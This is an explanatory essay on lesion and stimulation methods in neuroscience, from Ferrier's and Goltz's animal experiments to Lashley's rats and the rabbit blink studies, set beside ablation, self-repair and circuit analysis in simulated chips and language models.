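Part of the explanation is the corticospinal tract, a bundle of fibres that runs from the cortex to the spinal cord. In people and monkeys, some of these fibres end directly on the nerve cells that drive the hand muscles, whereas in most other mammals they end mainly on intermediate cells. People also have only a remnant of another pathway, which starts in the brainstem and helps other mammals compensate for damage to the tract. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, who traced degenerating fibres in Goltz's dogs, noted that a dog could run and leap with ease after nearly all the tract had degenerated on both sides.

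Monkeys and apes recover more than Ferrier's paralysed monkey suggested. In 1917 Sherrington and Albert Leyton reported that apes without the arm area of the motor cortex were at first paralysed, then regained most of their skilled movements, including peeling a banana. To find the tissue that had taken over, they stimulated the cortex next to the lesion and the motor cortex on the other side. Neither moved the recovered arm, and removing those areas caused no new loss in the arm. Around 1950 Paul Glees and Jonathan Cole made smaller lesions in monkeys, in the areas for the thumb or index finger. This time, stimulating the surrounding cortex did move the affected fingers, and removing it brought the weakness back. Neighbouring cortex may therefore compensate for a small lesion, while recovery from a large one has to depend on something else, probably the brainstem.

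Goltz had thought that recovery disproved localization, because an ability could not return if its centre were gone. When localizers answered that another area takes over, he said that they had given up their own doctrine. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that a function can depend on only one place, but it does not count against the weaker claim that a particular area normally performs the function in an undamaged brain.

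How complete a recovery looks also depends on the test. In 1968 Donald Lawrence and Henricus Kuypers cut the corticospinal tract on both sides in monkeys. The monkeys later walked and climbed. When offered food in round holes of different sizes, however, most of them could not pinch it out between finger and thumb as a normal monkey does, and scooped at it with the whole hand. Watching them climb would not have revealed this loss. Goltz's *Beobachtungen an Einem Affen mit Verstuemmeltem Grosshirn* (1899) describes a monkey from which he had removed frontal and temporal tissue in two operations. Its movements improved over time but remained clumsy.

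### The quarrel over the deaf monkey

Opponents of animal experiments prosecuted Ferrier after the congress for operating without a licence, but the case failed because Yeo, who had one, had done the surgery. *David Ferrier's second monkey (‘monkey F’)* (Larner and Griffiths, 2025) follows the deaf monkey through the trial and the dispute that followed. The monkey lived for thirteen months after its operation. Ferrier and Yeo then examined its brain, which the 1881 committee had not done. The upper temporal fold had almost disappeared on the left. On the right, the hot wire had burrowed under the lower half of the fold without destroying its surface. They concluded that this fold was the centre for hearing, because this monkey was deaf and another with damage to the folds below could still hear.

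Edward Schäfer, who had served on the committee, disagreed. He and Sanger Brown removed the same fold on both sides in six monkeys, and all six could still hear. In April 1888 Ferrier wrote in the journal *Brain* that he had examined two of these brains and that considerable parts of the fold were intact. He came close to accusing Schäfer of fraud by writing that Schäfer's drawings showed "his own idea, or wish".

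Schäfer replied three months later, in *On the Functions of the Temporal and Occipital Lobes*, with photographs and slices through both brains. One brain did seem to have a fold in the right place, but the slices showed that it was the insula, which had bulged into the gap left by the surgery. Someone who looked only at the surface could have made Ferrier's mistake in good faith. Schäfer also reprinted Ferrier's photographs of the deaf monkey, which showed more of the fold remaining than in Schäfer's own animals. If losing most of the fold had deafened Ferrier's monkey, Schäfer's monkeys should have been deaf too, since they had lost even more of it.

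Langley had already warned, in *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain* (1883), that the woodcuts of the brain of Goltz's dog in the committee's preliminary account were untrustworthy. The artist had drawn a thick mass of scar tissue at the back of the cortex as if it were healthy, and the editors had printed the pictures without showing them to the committee. This error made Goltz's lesion look smaller than it was, which favoured Ferrier's case.

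The two men also disagreed about the monkey's behaviour. Ferrier's notes, which he published only in 1888, recorded that the "totally deaf" animal sometimes turned its head when there was a noise. He and Yeo had put this down to coincidence, but Schäfer called it hearing. The physician Lauder Brunton tested several monkeys without knowing what had been done to them, and concluded that the two with temporal lesions could hear. But three monkeys that had never had an operation gave no definite sign of hearing when he rattled a door handle, and he thought that another, with damage only at the back of the brain, might be deaf. A monkey may hear a noise and ignore it, so tests like Brunton's could support Schäfer's claim that his monkeys heard but could not establish Ferrier's claim that his did not.

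A century later, Henry and Rickye Heffner removed most of this ambiguity by training macaques to respond to tones. After losing the auditory cortex on both sides, the animals at first seemed deaf, then recovered much of their hearing over the following weeks. Ferrier was right that this part of the cortex matters for hearing, and Schäfer was right that a monkey can hear without it. But the Heffners' results don't explain why Ferrier saw so little recovery in thirteen months. To settle such a case, researchers need brain slices covering the whole lesion, examined by someone other than the surgeon, and a behavioural test that healthy animals reliably pass.

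### Lashley's rats

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, measured his lesions more carefully than Goltz had. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported experiments on rats that had lost between about 2 and 80 percent of the cortex. He sliced each brain, transferred the outline of the damage to standard diagrams and calculated the share of cortex destroyed. In his hardest maze, which had eight blind alleys, the correlation between that share and the number of errors was about 0.75. The relation was weaker in easier mazes, and it seemed to matter little which part of the cortex was missing.

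Lashley summed up these results as mass action, meaning that performance declines in proportion to the amount of tissue lost, and equipotentiality, meaning that any remaining part of an area can carry out the function of the whole, perhaps less efficiently. He did not apply these ideas to everything the cortex does. He found, for example, that rats needed the visual cortex to distinguish shapes. Even for the maze, a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56 percent of the variation in errors (0.75 squared), so location could also have had some effect.

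Lashley also looked for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. He removed one brain area after another from trained animals and made knife cuts between areas to sever connections that a habit might use. In his 1950 review *In Search of the Engram*, he wrote that he had learned a good deal from this work about "what and where the memory trace is not". He added that he sometimes felt the evidence showed that learning was impossible.

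The main objection to Lashley's maze results, which Walter Hunter raised in 1930, is that a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch, hearing and the feel of its own movements. Suppose each of these five senses depends on its own tenth of the cortex, and losing any one adds ten errors. A lesion that destroys three of these areas adds thirty errors, no matter which three. No single area is necessary, because the rat can still use its other senses. Lashley would have seen both mass action and equipotentiality, even though every area in this imaginary rat does only one job.

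Lashley answered Hunter by blinding rats before training them in a maze. They learned it without sight, so by Hunter's account their visual cortex should not have mattered. But when Lashley removed it, they lost the habit. This result counts against the simplest form of Hunter's objection, though not against localization. A rat's visual cortex may do more than process sight, and large lesions at the back of the brain can also damage the hippocampus underneath, which later researchers found to be important for navigation.

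### A learned blink

Richard Thompson, another American psychologist, looked for a memory trace in a much simpler habit. If a rabbit repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink at the tone. In the early 1980s Thompson, David McCormick and their colleagues found that they could abolish the learned blink by destroying about a cubic millimetre of the interpositus nucleus, a cluster of cells deep in the cerebellum. The rabbit still blinked when the puff arrived, so it could feel the air and move its eyelid. It could also learn to blink at the tone with the other eye, which depends on the other side of the cerebellum, so it could still hear the tone and learn.

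The lesion alone did not prove that the memory was stored in the nucleus, which might only pass on a signal from a trace stored elsewhere. In 1993 David Krupa, Judith Thompson and Richard Thompson used a drug to temporarily silence small brain regions in rabbits during training. When they silenced the interpositus region, the rabbits did not blink at the tone, and after the drug wore off they had to learn the habit from the beginning. When they silenced the red nucleus, the next stage on the way to the eyelid, the rabbits did not blink during training either. But they blinked at the tone as soon as the drug wore off, which showed that they had learned the habit during training even though they could not perform it.

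The trace must therefore lie in the interpositus region or depend on activity there, not in the red nucleus or beyond it. Rabbits can learn this blink without a cerebral cortex, so Lashley could have removed every part of the cortex in turn without finding the trace. But Thompson's result does not show that Lashley was wrong about mazes, because a maze makes many more demands on an animal than a blink.

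### Temporary silencing and permanent loss

Temporary silencing can exaggerate what a part of the brain does, even though it seems a cleaner method than a lesion. Its effects come and go within hours, so the brain has no time to reorganise, and each animal can be compared with itself. Risa Kawai and colleagues (2015) taught rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, then destroyed their motor cortex on both sides. After about ten days of recovery, the rats still performed the sequence with its precise timing, but rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) instead silenced the motor cortex of trained rats with a drug, which severely disrupted the same skill.

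Otchy and colleagues found the same contrast in zebra finches, where they could trace the cause. A small region called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls song. Silencing Nif badly disrupted a bird's song. Destroying Nif also disrupted the song, but the song recovered within days. Recordings showed that losing input from Nif had disturbed HVC's activity, which returned to normal as the song recovered. HVC could control the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input. This closely resembles the diaschisis that von Monakow had described in stroke patients.

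A permanent lesion can mislead in the other direction, as with Broca's area, because other regions may have compensated by the time of the test. Kawai's lesions show that a rat can perform the lever sequence without motor cortex, and Otchy's silencing shows that suddenly losing it disrupts an intact rat. Neither result alone shows how much motor cortex normally contributes. Ablation in a language model is closer to Otchy's method than to Kawai's because the remaining weights stay unchanged. Other parts of the model may still compensate within a single run, which is called self-repair. The equivalent of Kawai's experiment would be to train the damaged model further and then test it again.

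### Rats on collapsing steps

Stimulating a rat's motor cortex moves its body, and recordings show that the region is active when the rat moves, but a rat without a motor cortex can do nearly everything a healthy rat can. Lopes and colleagues suspected that researchers had been using the wrong tests. Lashley had noticed signs that rats with cortical lesions adjusted poorly when something disturbed their balance, and other researchers had seen that cats with a damaged corticospinal tract had the most trouble the first time they met a new obstacle.

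Lopes and colleagues compared 11 rats with lesions in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimbs to 11 rats without lesions. After the lesioned rats had four weeks to recover, all the rats learned to run back and forth in the dark over a row of raised steps to get water. After four training sessions, the lesioned rats took an average of 4.4 seconds to cross and the others 4.6. The researchers could unlock any step so that it gave way under a rat's weight without warning. Over several sessions with unstable steps, both groups learned to cross quickly again. Both also changed their posture in the same way, depending on whether the steps had been stable on the previous trials.

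The first time the steps collapsed, most of the healthy rats either adjusted their stride or stopped to investigate the step. Eight of the 11 lesioned rats simply halted, some for several seconds, compared with one of the 11 healthy rats. Of five other rats with larger lesions, two kept walking over the collapsing steps for several trials as if nothing had changed. In three rats with intact brains, electrodes over the motor cortex recorded a large response that peaked about 70 milliseconds after a paw landed on an unstable step, before the rat had visibly reacted.

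A rat can be surprised in this way only once, so the main result comes from a single moment in each of 22 animals. Lopes and colleagues chose to study that moment closely only after noticing that two of the rats with the largest lesions slowed down on unstable steps. Another laboratory should repeat the test with the prediction fixed in advance. The finding does fit the earlier reports on cats and a later experiment in which mice needed their motor cortex to respond to unexpected changes in what they sensed.

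If Lopes and colleagues had measured only average crossing times, they would have concluded that these rats did not need the motor cortex. The lesion looked harmless while the rats crossed a familiar path, and its serious effect appeared only when the path first collapsed. Similarly, Lawrence and Kuypers's monkeys looked healthy until they had to pick food out of a small hole. Any claim that a function is or is not localized in some part is therefore relative to a task. In a language model, an average over thousands of routine sentences could hide the effect of removing a part that matters only when a text takes an unexpected turn. Researchers should test those cases separately before calling the part unnecessary.

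## Removing parts of chips and language models

A researcher who removes part of a simulated chip or a language model avoids the surgical problems that troubled Goltz and Schäfer. The researcher can remove exactly the intended part and test the same system whole and damaged any number of times. The remaining mistakes are in what the researcher infers from the results, and they are easiest to see in a machine engineers already understand.

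### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari game console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

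Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were needed for some games but not others, and some of them for only one game. Someone reasoning from lesions in the usual way would call a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor."

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", although every measurement behind it was correct. Transistors make up small general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If one transistor carries a digit when a sum gets large, and only Donkey Kong of the three games adds large numbers while it starts, removing that transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game might need it too. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program on the game cartridge, not in the processor. The 1,565 "unnecessary" transistors are not spare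 parts either, since starting three games uses only some of what the chip can do.

Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Broca had made a similar point when he blamed the failures of localization on poor analysis of the functions.

Unlike the chip, which ran games from separate cartridges, a language model stores general machinery and particular knowledge in the same weights, so a part that serves a single fact could exist. But a researcher who tests three tasks and finds an attention head that only one of them requires has no better evidence that the head is specific to that task than Jonas and Kording had that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

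### What replaces the missing part

The later layers of a language model use the outputs of earlier parts, so a researcher who removes a part has to replace its output with other numbers. The simplest replacement is zero. Researchers can also use the part's average output over many texts, or its output on another text picked at random.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these choices can have very different effects. They study pairs of statements that differ only in whether the stated fact is true. Let *m* be the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and let Δ be its value on the other statement minus its value on the present one. Setting the neuron to *v* then gives a dose of

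λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes its information about whether the statement is true, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it would have for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 5. On the true statement Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5, a push towards "false" five times as strong as the false statement itself would produce. On the false statement Δ is 2 and the dose is 5, which makes the correct signal five times stronger. The researcher meant to delete the signal but sent the model a strong "false" signal both times. Using the neuron's average value, say 5, gives a dose of 0 for this pair. But if the neuron's values on another pair are 7 and 5, the same average gives the true statement a dose of −1, because 5 is the neuron's value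 on the false statement.

Researchers can also damage the weights instead of the activity. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, cover a grid of weights *W* with a random mask *M* of ones and zeros:

*W*′ = *W* ⊙ *M*

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry of the mask. Each entry is zero with probability *s*, the severity of the lesion, so a severity of 0.25 deletes about a quarter of the weights.

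All these methods face the objection that removing a part puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Its later layers learned to work with the activity of an intact model. If the damaged model fails a task, the missing part may have performed that task, or the later layers may be unable to handle the unfamiliar input. The same problem arose with Otchy's finches, because silencing Nif disturbed a region that could control the song without Nif.

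Roll and colleagues accept the objection and treat a lesion as a stress test, which need not reveal what the part normally does. They also repeated some of their lesions with the deleted weights set to the average of the whole grid instead of zero, and got similar results. But positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so the replacement values were only about 0.2 percent as large as the weights they replaced. The two lesions were therefore almost identical, and the similar results provide little evidence for or against the objection. When the researchers used the average of each row or column, which is somewhat further from zero, the results were less similar to those from setting the weights to zero.

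### Artificial aphasias

Roll and colleagues tested whether damage to different parts of a model causes different kinds of language failure. They used five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. In each lesion, they damaged one of seven grids of weights in one layer. Four of the grids belong to the attention heads. The query and key grids determine which earlier words a head draws on, and the value and output grids determine what it copies from them. The other three grids, called gate, up and down, make up the feed-forward network.

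The damaged models answered 20 prompts, including requests to describe a first job, repeat the word "catastrophe" and say whether people cut grass with an axe. The 2,528 lesions yielded 112,426 outputs. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms taken from aphasia tests.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8 percent after attention damage, but the mix of symptoms differed more. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, such as the word "the" repeated over and over, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. The effects depended on which weights were deleted as well as how many. Deleting every key weight in the first 13 layers of Gemma cut its answers to about a tenth of their normal length, but deleting the same number of weights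 at random left the length almost unchanged.

Attention and feed-forward damage produce different symptoms on average, but the difference is small. Given the symptoms of a single lesion in a model it was not trained on, a classifier identified which kind of part was damaged only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemma 4's scores for a sample of the outputs also differed between the two kinds of damage, but the symptoms responsible for the difference were not the same as in Gemini's scores.

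Symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Missing function words and other grammatical symptoms peaked after damage to the earliest layers, and most problems of meaning peaked in the first half of the model. Malformed words and false starts peaked about 60 percent of the way through, and damage beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that the later layers deal more with the form of the text because they are closer to the output. But they scaled each symptom separately to show where it peaked, which hides how rare some symptoms were. The average phonological symptom (one involving the sounds or forms of words) appeared in only 0.2 percent of outputs, so its peak is based on few cases.

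### The mismatch with human aphasia

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 transcripts of human speech in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. The meaning was unclear in 45.2 percent of the transcripts and 14.4 percent of the models' outputs. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2 percent of the transcripts and 0.3 percent of the outputs. The models got stuck repeating themselves more often, in 43.4 percent of outputs compared with 10.9 percent of transcripts.

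Human symptoms also tended to occur together. In a smaller set that speech specialists had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted one of the classical syndromes, and none of the 255 model texts did. Some lesions produced profiles that resembled a human group, but only one match remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In that match, damage to the key grid resembled anomic aphasia, in which people struggle to find words, but it resembled the speech of people without aphasia almost as closely.

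An even more basic problem is that the undamaged models had many of the same symptoms. On the open-ended prompts, repetition, stock phrases and wandering off topic had an average rate of 32.3 percent in undamaged models and 33.4 percent in damaged ones. These failures probably came more from how the models generated text, always choosing the most likely next token, than from the lesions.

Fridriksson and colleagues, whose maps from stroke patients appeared earlier, judged the resemblance more favourably. They added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, then asked it to name pictures and complete sentences. They used a formula fitted to patients to predict, from the model's errors, where a brain lesion would be. They then compared this prediction with the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The prediction matched these patients'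 lesions better than those of randomly chosen patients in 67 percent of the naming conditions and 68 percent of the sentence conditions, though the average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

Part of that agreement is built into the method. If the formula works for patients at all, it will turn any roughly human set of errors into a lesion like those of patients with similar errors, even if the errors were generated at random. The result therefore shows that the model's errors fall within the human range, but it is little evidence of how the model is organised. The two experiments also found different effects in early layers, which were the most vulnerable in Roll's models but relatively robust in Fridriksson's. This may be because the models differed, or because deleting weights has different effects from adding noise to them.

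Roll and colleagues then tested a larger model, with 7 billion weights, and found that ablating any single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The contrast between gate and key weights returned when they damaged several layers at once. Deleting a quarter of the gate weights made the model fall into repetition in 41 percent of its outputs, compared with 2 percent for the same damage to the key weights.

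### Backup heads and self-repair

Interpretability researchers had already seen models keep working after losing parts that seemed important. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, others that had contributed little began to supply the name. The researchers called these backup heads. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind found similar compensation between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. A 2024 study by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that this kind of compensation, also called self-repair, is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause.

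*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy calculation to distinguish self-repair from erasure, which look alike under ablation. One part of the model contributes *x* and a later part adds *f*, so the output is *x* + *f*. Normally *x* equals the correct value, *u*. In self-repair, *f* is zero while *x* is present and becomes *u* when *x* is removed. In erasure, *f* is always −*x*, so the later part cancels the earlier one. Removing *x* leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though *x* normally supplies the answer in self-repair and never affects the output in erasure.

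Later work suggests that parts of a model routinely oppose each other even when the model is undamaged. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to a model's activity on ordinary text. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had added. When the researchers strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. GPT-2, the model in which Wang's group first found backup heads, does not show this pattern, so corrections between neighbouring layers cannot explain every case of self-repair.

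Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that a model does not react to damage at all. They found one or two neurons in each of four models that carry about half of the signal for judging a statement true or false, then varied the dose to those neurons and measured the effect of later parts on the verdict. If *r* is a later part, its contribution followed a straight line:

*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here ownᵣ is a fixed amount and γᵣ is the slope. If γᵣ is negative, the part counteracts the main neurons whenever they are active. Weakening those neurons also weakens this counteracting effect, which looks like a repair. A true backup would stay at its resting value until the signal was lost and then switch on. Of 81 later parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the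 results at doses the researchers had held back.

The study covers a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues picked the later parts because their output favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "wrong". They also returned to the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test showed the linear relationship, all with negative slopes. At least some of the backup heads were therefore already at work before anyone removed anything.

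### How much of the damage a model repairs

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of a loss the rest of a model makes up. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and took as their measure the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". (These scores, called logits, are what the model converts into probabilities.) They then removed the heads that retrieve the name and split the effect into parts:

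*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

*D* is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and *H* is the harm that reaches the output. *R* is the gain from heads that normally lower the answer's score but lower it less after the removal. *B* is the change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and *N* is a small correction for the model's final rescaling of its activity.

Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which *R* supplied 0.32 and *B* 0.51. *B* could include other parts that had been opposing the removed heads, so a large *B* does not refute Ahmad and colleagues.

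Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family after removing enough heads from each to cause a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, recovered about 0.55 logits, so it ended up very slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, still ended up about 0.38 logits worse. Before the removal, the small model had been suppressing the answer by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so it had much more suppression that could be lifted.

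This seems to contradict Roll's finding that the larger model was harder to damage. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) suggests an explanation. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, and removing the five most obvious ones did not abolish the ability in any model tested. The loss ranged from 3.6 to 63.7 percent, and the smallest losses were in two of the larger models. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, 443 of the 1,024 heads supported the ability. Removing all 443 destroyed 97.1 percent of it, while removing 443 others destroyed only 2.9 percent.

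A large model may thus spread a job over so many parts that removing a few causes little loss, even if the model repairs less of any loss that does occur. Gupta and colleagues kept the size of the loss the same and compared how much of it was repaired. An ordinary ablation instead fixes the number of parts removed, so its result mixes the size of the loss with the amount of repair. Lashley's rats that could navigate by several senses had a similar redundancy. A group containing 43 percent of a model's heads is also a very weak case of localization.

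Testing heads one at a time can miss such groups. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 lesions, nearly all involving several heads, that reduced the median number of correct answers out of 15 from 8.5 to 4. Restoring all the heads raised the median to 8, but restoring only the most helpful head tested raised it to 5.5.

### Removing heads to improve a model

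Removing a part can also make a model better at something. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, removed each attention head in turn from three models with about 3 billion weights each. They took the ten heads whose removal helped most on a task and tried removing every combination of up to three. They then tested the best combination on questions they had not used in the search. One model, SmolLM3, rose from 70.4 to 83.5 percent accuracy in arithmetic without further training.

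Removing the heads improved scores in all 12 pairings of a model with a task. The tasks also included programming, reading questions and choosing the sensible end to a story. Most gains were between one and three percentage points. The researchers chose the heads without using the final test questions, so the gains cannot simply come from picking heads that happened to do well on those questions.

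Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a miniature model that learns two tasks. Task A requires the model to ignore a certain input, and task B requires it to multiply that input by 2. If the model must treat the input the same way in both tasks, the best compromise is to multiply it by 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, training puts this compromise into a single head. Removing that head reduces the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4. The head therefore harms performance on task A even though it carries out the best compromise between the two tasks. Nobody has shown that this happened in SmolLM3, but the example is a reason to test other abilities before calling a head useless.

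A second brain lesion can relieve the effects of a first. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats ignored everything on one side after losing the visual cortex of the opposite hemisphere. They turned towards objects there again after he removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, from the undamaged side of the brain. Thirty years later Patrik Vuilleumier and colleagues described a patient who stopped noticing things on the left after a stroke in the right parietal lobe, then abruptly recovered after a second stroke in the left frontal lobe. The usual explanation is that the two sides of the brain compete to direct attention, so the first lesion weakens one side and the second restores the balance by weakening the other.

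The patient and SmolLM3 both show that an intact part can interfere with an ability that other parts support. But the patient's second stroke corrected an imbalance that the first had caused, while SmolLM3 had no earlier damage. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the removed heads interfered with arithmetic because they helped with something else.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often look beyond single parts for a circuit, a subset of a model's parts and connections that produces a behaviour. They commonly test a circuit by removing everything else and checking whether it still gives the model's answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one circuit can pass this test.

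They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as steps of logic. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "A without B" and "B without A". They found 45,543 readings that fitted, an average of about 536 per circuit.

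The total exaggerates the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. But Méloux and colleagues also started from the two recipes just described and looked for neurons that behaved like their steps. They changed the activity of those neurons and checked that the output changed as it would if the network followed that recipe. Both recipes matched the network perfectly, in 159 different arrangements altogether. A researcher who had thought of only one recipe would have found it and probably stopped looking.

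Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, up to about four tasks. The researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are far from language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

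*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) links these results to self-repair, because redundant pathways can hide the effect of an ablation and let several different circuits pass a test of sufficiency. The paper recommends using more targeted interventions to tell the pathways apart and running the same analysis on networks with random weights.

### What an ablation can establish

Suppose a researcher removes one attention head and the model no longer completes the sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". This shows only that the rest of the model could not produce the answer on this prompt, with this replacement for the head's output. To call the head necessary for the fact, the researcher also needs the same result with other wordings and other replacement values. Claiming that the fact is located in the head also requires comparisons with other heads and other facts. Even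 then, the head may only be a connection, like Gall's medulla.

If the model still answers "Paris", the researcher can conclude that the head is not necessary for that answer. The head may still supply most of the answer in the intact model. To find out, the researcher can measure the head's direct contribution before removing it, as Gupta and colleagues did, then remove it together with the parts whose contributions rise when it is removed. If the answer disappears only when all of them are removed, the head was part of a redundant group. If the head made no direct contribution and removing it along with other parts never changes the answer, the researcher has good evidence that this answer does not depend on the head, though the answer to another prompt might.

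## Stimulating the brain and steering a model

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary for a function, and stimulation tests whether it is sufficient. Physiologists have stimulated the cortex with electric current since 1870. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they steer a model by adding a direction to its activity while it runs. An experimenter may be able to produce a behaviour from a site that doesn't normally produce it, but both methods can be very persuasive because they let the experimenter make something happen at will.

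### Moving a dog's leg with electricity

For much of the nineteenth century, physiologists thought the cortex could not be excited, because they had cut it, burned it and passed current through it without seeing a muscle move. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig exposed the brains of dogs and touched the surface with two blunt electrodes, using a battery current just strong enough to feel on the tip of the tongue. At certain spots, the current made muscles on the opposite side of the body contract, in the front leg at one spot and the hind leg at another. Gamboa describes how they used a weak current, because a stronger one at the same spot moved more muscles, and shifted the electrodes to find how far each area extended. When they removed the area for the front leg, the dog moved that leg abnormally.

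Fritsch and Hitzig concluded that some mental functions, and probably all of them, depend on circumscribed centres in the cortex (quoted in Krug, Salzman and Waddell, 2015, *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*). This conclusion goes far beyond their experiment, which was on leg and face muscles. Others had come close to the same discovery. In *New York Academy of Medicine*, a report of a medical meeting in 1880, a physician recalled that in 1869 he had accidentally made an anaesthetised dog wag its tail by applying current to its brain, but had not followed it up.

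Ferrier extended the work to monkeys and other animals. He used an induction coil, whose rapidly alternating current he could apply for longer without damaging the tissue. In one monkey, battery shocks made the forearm jerk, while the coil made it turn and bend smoothly. Stimulating other spots made the monkey draw its arm back as if swimming, or clench its fist. When he stimulated the uppermost fold of the temporal lobe, the opposite ear pricked up and the head and eyes turned, which he took as a sign that the monkey heard something. He and Yeo later destroyed this fold in the monkey they showed in London in 1881.

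The front of the frontal lobes and the whole of the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, gave almost no response. Ferrier could detect only effects that reached the muscles, so the lack of movement did not mean that the occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex, had no function.

The effect of stimulating the motor cortex also depends on how long the current is on. In 2002 Michael Graziano's team reported that stimulating one spot for half a second or more makes a monkey perform a whole action. Earlier researchers had mostly used pulses of about 50 milliseconds, which cause only twitches. According to Discover magazine, sceptics such as Paul Cheney reply that long stimulation spreads and sets off many muscles at once. The disagreement continues a nineteenth-century dispute over whether the motor cortex represents complete movements or only their components. Ward's *Muscles or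 Movements?* traces that dispute back to Hughlings Jackson.

### Spreading current and Goltz's twitching foot

The first objection to these experiments was that the current might spread to deeper structures already known to control movement. In 1873 Eugène Dupuy laid the nerve of a frog's leg on the back of an animal's brain and applied current to the front. The frog's muscle contracted, so some current had travelled the length of the hemisphere.

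Ferrier accepted that current spreads but denied that this explained the movements. Stimulating the corpus striatum, the deep structure that critics thought was responsible, contracted muscles all over the opposite side of the body, whereas stimulating the cortex could move just a few. Stimulating the insula, which lies directly over the corpus striatum, caused no movement, while stimulating spots further away did. Two French physiologists, Carville and Duret, happened on further evidence in a dog that did not respond to even the strongest currents at the usual spots. They found a large, fluid-filled cavity beneath its cortex. The fluid could still have conducted current to the corpus striatum, but the nerve fibres from the cortex had been severed.

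These results make it unlikely that current leaking into the corpus striatum caused the movements, but the electrodes might have excited the fibres just below the cortex rather than the cortex itself. In 1874 John Burdon Sanderson removed the grey matter at responsive spots, stimulated the exposed fibres and got the same movements. Dupuy burned away the cortex and waited a month. Irritating the scar still moved the muscles, according to *New York Academy of Medicine*. Ferrier answered that movements which at first require the cortex later become automatic and are controlled by deeper structures. This might explain why the animal could still move, but not how a stimulus applied to a scar reached those structures. Fibres degenerate within weeks of losing their cells, so if Dupuy had destroyed the whole spot, the stimulus probably spread to other tissue.

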